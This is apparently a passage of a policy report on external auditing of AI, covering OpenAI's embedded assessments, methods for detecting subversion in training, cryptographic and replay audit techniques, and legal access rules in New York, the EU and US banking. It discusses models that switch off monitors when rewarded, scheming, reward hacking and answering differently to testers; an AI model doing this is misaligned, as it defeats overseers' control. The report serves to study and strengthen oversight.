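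The pledges did not specify how long evaluators would stay or what they could publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising disputes. OpenAI published its own principles a day later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that a company's tests are poor.

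### What the four assessors may see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce published its own terms. In the table below, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
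|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive AI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including cases that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
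| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; transcripts; safety documents |

This goes well beyond black-box access. Goodfire has white-box access, and the others have a good deal of outside-the-box access. METR can set its own priorities within the run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December, including the Christmas holidays.

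The outside assessors can still see far less than an employee can. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the limited access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

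The missing messages matter because an assessor has to request each further item. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. An employee might learn from a chat between engineers that a monitor had been failing for a week, while an assessor who has only the monitor's official records might never think to ask about it.

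OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also described the access as deep, which is fair compared with 2025, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" and OpenAI did not deliver it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme, plausibly, as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord.

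### Did training reward subversion?

Apollo Research is checking the most ambitious claims, which concern subversion. It defines subversion as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims to continue safely: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, no model has attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The first three claims depend partly on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, an absence of flagged cases would prove little.

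The claim about training is about rewards, so an assessor needs each attempt's score as well as its transcript. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In two attempts it switches off a monitor and then passes. In the other six it leaves the monitor alone and passes twice. The average score is 4/8 = 0.5 overall, 1 for the attempts that switched off the monitor, and 0.33 for the others. Training therefore makes switching off the monitor more likely, although nobody meant to reward it.

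If the scoring code instead gave 0 to any attempt that touched the monitor, the average would be 2/8 = 0.25, and training would discourage the behaviour. Reading the code can therefore provide some evidence of what training encourages. But the code can penalise only the tampering it detects, so the assessor also has to search the transcripts for cases the code missed.

Random sampling is too weak for that search. Even if a sample of 3,000 attempts turned up no rewarded subversion, a training run with ten million attempts could still contain about 10,000 cases. The assessor would do better to look first where subversion is most likely, such as in tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and to use sampling to estimate what the search missed.

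Checkpoints provide separate evidence, because an assessor can put each one in the same tempting situation many times and measure how often it attempts subversion. If the rate rose from 1% early in training to 6% at the end, something in between probably encouraged it, even if nobody found the transcripts responsible. Such a trend is plausible. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly put the preferences of whatever grades them above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Repeating part of the training without the suspect tasks would give stronger evidence of the cause, but would be much more expensive.

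The assessor should also examine records of changes made during training. If OpenAI found a faulty task and removed it, the assessor should ask whether the company went back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on that task or continued with the affected model.

This evidence covers only the training that the assessor can examine. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and objected to an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Nightingale concluded that the access was too narrow to assess the claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI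 Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Chen may be right that OpenAI meant to widen the access later. But the company's announcement had promised "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, for the first stage alone, so Apollo Research has the better case on what OpenAI offered. The difference is important because a model can learn subversion in one stage of training and keep it through the next. With access to one stage, the most that Apollo Research could conclude is that it found no sign of rewarded subversion there. Without a legal power to demand records, all it can do is negotiate and complain publicly. (OpenAI has also used assessments like these as an argument against government-led oversight, Faisal notes, which makes the terms more than a private matter.)

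### Rules on publication and on what staff say

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This right is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts.

Transluce controls its report, subject to similar redactions, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models. If it found serious deception in an unreleased model and little in the released ones, its public report would contain only the reassuring results. These terms are stricter than those for the August investigators, who could publish their findings about an internal model. The newer terms are better in another respect, because the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's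 board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee's members can act on findings that the public never sees, though outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have.

The rules on conversations with employees are tighter. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for two weeks, for example, Apollo Research would need either logs showing the gap or OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could disclose that and explain how it limited the assessors' conclusions. A rule like this is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken.

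The rule on which employees may talk to the assessors is harder to defend. According to NPR, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That doesn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing, and such employees may have the most useful information.

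### Why companies hold back

Trade secrets account for many of the restrictions. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, points out in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* that a company has little control over what outsiders do with information once they have it, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Raw chains of thought are particularly sensitive, presumably because competitors could use them to train their own models. But a company can also cite trade secrecy to withhold information that isn't secret, and outsiders can't check whether a redacted figure really was.

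Privacy was less of an obstacle in August because the transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests. To learn how ChatGPT treats the public, an assessor would need people's conversations, which may include their health problems or their employers' documents. The company can remove names or return only totals, as Amsterdam did, but the assessor then has to trust whoever prepares the data.

Security is a strong reason to control how assessors work, but a weaker reason to exclude them. Anyone who copied a model's parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards, and each extra account gives an attacker another possible route to them. OpenAI therefore provides Transluce's staff with devices and an on-site workspace, and screens each person. GovAI sees security as a reason to embed assessors, since a company can enforce stronger security in its own offices than on a visitor's computer.

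Even if a company shared everything, few outsiders could use it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained a version to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. According to OpenAI, few organisations outside the largest labs could have repeated that experiment, so it asked outside experts to review its methods and results instead. They found gaps, and OpenAI changed its procedure. Such a review can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still rely on the company's figures. The $400,000 in credits for the August investigation suggests how much three people can spend in a few weeks on analysis, without training any models.

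### Auditors who depend on their hosts

OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers in 2025, whatever their results. METR and Transluce decline payment, which removes one source of pressure. The hiring company pymetrics dealt with the same problem by paying its auditors in full before they reported. But unpaid assessors still depend on OpenAI for access, computing power and future invitations. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but has not yet agreed the details. METR's admission about the August report suggests that this kind of dependence can influence even unpaid assessors.

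Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on several studies, which helps its staff know where to look. Its public complaint in December is some evidence that it can still challenge OpenAI. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it deserves less weight as independent evidence.

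OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which usually delay a move from auditor to employee, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Neither measure changes who chooses the assessors. A contract that OpenAI could not end or decline to renew because of a critical report would protect their independence more.

### Checking without full disclosure

Some technical methods let an auditor check a claim without seeing everything behind it. OpenMined's PySyft resembles the mock-model arrangement that Casper and colleagues discuss. The auditor writes a test using fake data. If the company approves the code, the test runs on the real data and the auditor receives only the answer. The auditor still can't tell whether the company loaded the right data, and the company can reject awkward questions.

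A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that reduces how much an auditor and a company have to trust each other. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, so only that chip can decrypt material sent to it. The chip also computes a hash of the software it is running. The auditor and the company can therefore agree on a program and check the hash to confirm that the chip is running it. The auditor then sends in encrypted test questions, and the company sends in encrypted model parameters. The company doesn't see the questions, which it could otherwise train the model to answer, and the auditor doesn't see the parameters.

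The auditing institute AVERI took part in a pilot of this method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the method added less than 5% in computing overhead. The engineering work was a larger burden. Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source components would have taken too much work, so some of Google's proprietary code remained, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the chip's report of what it was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google about what was running, which the enclave was supposed to prove.

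Even a perfect enclave proves only that the agreed program ran on the material the company supplied, which could include a safer model than the one its customers use. To rule this out, the auditor would need a hash of the parameters in the enclave and reliable evidence that the live service runs parameters with the same hash.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the secret parameters and data without revealing them. It then computes a proof that, for example, a training step correctly applied the agreed formula to those parameters and data. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing them. Xia, Xu and Wang describe two systems that do this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Generating the proofs takes extra computation, so an older system proves only a random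 selection of steps. The guarantee covers only the rules written into the proof, so a developer could prove that it applied its reward formula correctly at every step even if the formula rewarded subversion.

In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) propose a method that requires less computation, in which an auditor repeats parts of the training. Their example is a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether it did the work as agreed. At every step, the company records a hash of the training state and the data. At regular intervals, it also saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training, including the state of the random-number generator. When training ends, it seals the records so that any later change would be detectable. The auditor picks random steps only after the records are sealed, then restores the nearest checkpoint before each one,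 reruns the training from there, and compares the results with the sealed records.

If the company altered k of N steps and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is

1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)]

For a run of 200 steps, this gives:

| Altered steps | Chance of picking one when checking 10 steps | Steps to check for a 90% chance |
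|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 41 |

The true chance of detection can be higher because the auditor also reruns the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen one. Even so, spot checks are likely to miss a single change, though they work well against widespread cheating.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching cheating by checking more of the steps where the reported loss or the size of the update looked unusual. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, but only 1 of 15 steps where the company had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the targeted method cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate scenarios, but took 38% longer than random checks when none of the skipped updates fell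 in the unusual group. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect therefore can't predict whether the targeted method will save time.

The auditor in this system has to see the parameters and data for the steps it repeats, so the method protects fewer secrets than the other two. The auditor also has to rerun the computation exactly. The team managed this for 2,100 steps of fine-tuning, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It would be far harder for OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, because the auditor would also have to reproduce the agents' interactions with other software.

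Replay doesn't detect harmful training data that the company openly recorded, or an auditor who colludes with the company. It could help check Apollo Research's claim about training by confirming that the scores in OpenAI's records were the ones training used. Someone would still have to read the attempts and decide which were subversion.

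## What the law lets an auditor see: New York City and the European Union

OpenAI was free to refuse the agreements its outside assessors worked under, but a law can remove that choice. New York City requires employers who use hiring software to commission a yearly audit of its results, but gives the auditor no right to see the training data or the code. The European Union's AI Act lets public authorities demand datasets and, as a last resort, source code, but most of the duties they would check don't apply until December 2027.

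### New York's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Since enforcement began in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. For a tool that scores people, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave such combinations out. The rules do not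 cover age or disability.

Using the median can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the employer interviews only the top 10%.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 260 | 240 | 0.92 |
| Scored in the top 10% | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |

The employer has to publish only the first ratio, although the second describes who gets an interview.

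Pooled data can also hide a disparity. An employer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's tool selected 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor adds the records of a larger employer, where the tool selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the combined ratio is 0.94.

An auditor can do all of these calculations with only a table of each applicant's group and result. The auditor doesn't have to ask who was in the training data, what the model was trained to predict, whether people with high scores do the job better, or whether the code works as the vendor describes. A tool that scored people at random would pass, as it would have passed the pymetrics audit.

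The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and normally pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in either company. An auditor who reports embarrassing figures can still lose next year's contract. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination.

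### Few audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside it. Under the city's rules, a score counts as substantially assisting a decision if it is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule them. An employer who gives a score and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that no audit is necessary, and an outsider would see only that there was no report, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

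Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Hiring tools may treat groups that evenly, but employers with worse ratios also have an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits and included about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

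New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is when enforcement matters most, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints are unlikely to make up for this, because applicants often don't know that software screened them.

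The penalties are modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A large employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would risk about $546,500 in fines for the missing audit, but very little if the agency didn't detect the violation. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

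Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required employers to tell people when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law targets discrimination directly, but someone still has to find evidence of it.

### Europe's data rules and their new dates

The AI Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring and deciding on public benefits, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The main test in Article 10, as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), is that these systems' training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

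Rotterdam's training data, which included very few young people, would be hard to defend under that test. But Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Technical standards were supposed to give developers and auditors more detail, but they are late.

That delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. As of December 2026, no developer has to comply with Article 10.

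Many systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling it to new customers in the meantime. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For systems that are retrained regularly, as Rotterdam's was every year, the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

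One new provision, Article 4a, already applies. It lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data would do. This helps with the problem Rotterdam faced, where the welfare files did not record people's origins. However, the developer may not let other parties see the data and must delete them after correcting the bias. These conditions protect people's privacy, but they also make it harder to check whether a bias control worked, because an outside auditor who arrives later may be unable to repeat the developer's test.

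### Who can demand what, and in which order

The Act gives access to three kinds of examiner. National market surveillance authorities check systems on sale, much as they check toys or machinery. Certifying bodies, known in the Act as notified bodies, assess some systems before sale. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All three must start with less intrusive evidence.

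| | National authority | Certifying body | AI Office, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Documentation and datasets | Documentation and datasets | Documents and information from the developer |
| Next | Tests and audits based on them | More tests by the developer, then its own | An evaluation of the model, through an API or other means |
| If necessary | Source code | The trained model and its parameters | Source code |

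The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 74* sets the rules for access by national authorities. Developers must give them "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what the authority needs for its task. An authority can see source code only if it makes a reasoned request, the code is necessary for judging whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

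An authority might meet the second condition in a case like the civil-war models. If it followed the documented method with the developer's data and could not reproduce the reported accuracy, it would have a good reason to ask for the code.

Article 74 does not mention the trained model's parameters, which the journalists in Rotterdam needed to calculate any scores. An authority may be able to obtain the model through its general powers over products, but a clear right to run it would be more useful than a right to read the code.

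The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* lets certifying bodies require more tests, run their own if the developer's are unsatisfactory, and ask for the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means have failed. If a body refuses certification because the training data don't meet the requirements, it must explain what was wrong with the data. The developer then has to retrain the system before applying again, which is a more direct consequence than most audits elsewhere have.

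But certifying bodies will assess only a small share of high-risk systems. Among the listed uses, the Act currently involves them only for biometrics, such as systems that recognise faces or emotions. Developers of hiring and welfare systems will assess themselves. Certifying bodies will also assess some AI in products that already need outside approval, including medical devices. As in New York, the developer chooses and pays the body, though it must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another.

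### What authorities can use now

Article 74 has applied since August 2026 because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet, and neither do the requirements that access to source code is meant to help check. The rights to access datasets and code will therefore probably be of little use before December 2027.

Authorities can already use their general product-safety powers to enforce rules that are in force, such as the bans on certain AI practices. These powers include inspecting without notice and getting product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets authorities do both remotely. Anonymous testing is particularly valuable for AI because some models give different answers depending on who seems to be asking.

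The AI Office has broader powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the Digital Omnibus, its staff can enter business premises, copy records and question employees. They can also order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. If a company disobeys a formal order, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual sales of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day.

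Authorities could use such powers to answer some of the questions that X left open when it published its code without the weights. But the powers exist to enforce the AI Act, which does not treat a social-media feed as high-risk simply because it ranks posts. Under the Digital Omnibus, the review of AI inside a large platform starts with the risk assessments and audits required by another law, the Digital Services Act.

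Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, in particular after a warning from its panel of scientists. In both cases it first consults a board of national representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, and companies that refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

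An implementing regulation from the European Commission sets out the procedure. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under the draft, access could include model weights, the company's internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model, which would be close to the access an employee has. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful how far the power extends to a model that a company uses only internally.

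Outsiders may not find out when authorities use these powers. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on AI systems that break the rules and on commitments it has made binding, but it does not require the office to publish its requests for data or code. An investigation that began in August could still be under way unannounced.

### Banks and incident reports in the United States

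American bank supervisors describe something much closer to a full technical audit than New York's law does, but they don't require it. The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks examine a model's purpose, assumptions and choice of data, test it on data from a later period, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. Under the guidance, reviewers should have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed.

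The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines model risk as the risk of harmful *financial* consequences, so a bank could follow it and still overlook a profitable model that treats one group of borrowers unfairly.

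Banks that buy models might not receive the code or data, because vendors treat them as proprietary. Under the guidance, banks should still validate such models by learning how they were designed and comparing their predictions with outcomes. A large bank can make access a condition of the purchase, but a smaller one may have to accept what the vendor offers.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition is narrow, centring on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the only outside investigation, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. Under a broader reporting duty, the state would at least have known that there was something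 to investigate.

### Should access be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory access is that voluntary access depends on the consent of an organization that may have something to hide. Rotterdam, for example, never released the outcomes. An authority with legal powers can also order a company to preserve records, and can punish false answers. Fines don't help an auditor detect substituted answers, but they make cheating riskier.

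Companies object that access exposes their secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that even queries through an API can help someone copy a model's abilities, extract training data or find ways around its safeguards. The risk is smaller with a public authority, which has a duty of confidentiality and doesn't compete with the company.

Auditors measuring a fairness gap can reasonably start with the least intrusive evidence, because access to a model's internals adds little. But the AI Act makes authorities and certifying bodies exhaust other checks before seeking that access, even when a dishonest developer could falsify those checks. An exception for cases with evidence of manipulation would be sensible.

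Cost is a more practical objection. The EU justified its postponement partly by saying that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It also lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation, which saves them money but may leave an authority with less to check. Authorities also have costs. The AI Office can recover its own from companies that break the rules, but it has to pay for investigations that find no violations. New York's experience suggests that a law is of little use if the enforcing agency cannot recognise violations.

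The most serious objection to compulsory audits is that a company may get credit for passing a review that could not have found the important problems, which the German Marshall Fund calls "audit-washing." It gives the example of the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires in some settlements, which measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken wiretapping laws.

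A critical audit can also fail if nobody has to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report in 2020 harshly criticized its decisions on hate speech and voter suppression. The company promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals, and no one could compel it to do so.

Local Law 144 has both weaknesses, since its audits address one narrow question and the law requires no changes if the results are bad. The figures are still worth publishing, because researchers can compare them and applicants can cite them. The name "bias audit" is part of the problem, because it implies a much wider examination. Wright and colleagues prefer "disparate impact study". If the city adopted that term, employers would have no extra work, and applicants would be less likely to think someone had checked whether the tool can identify good employees.
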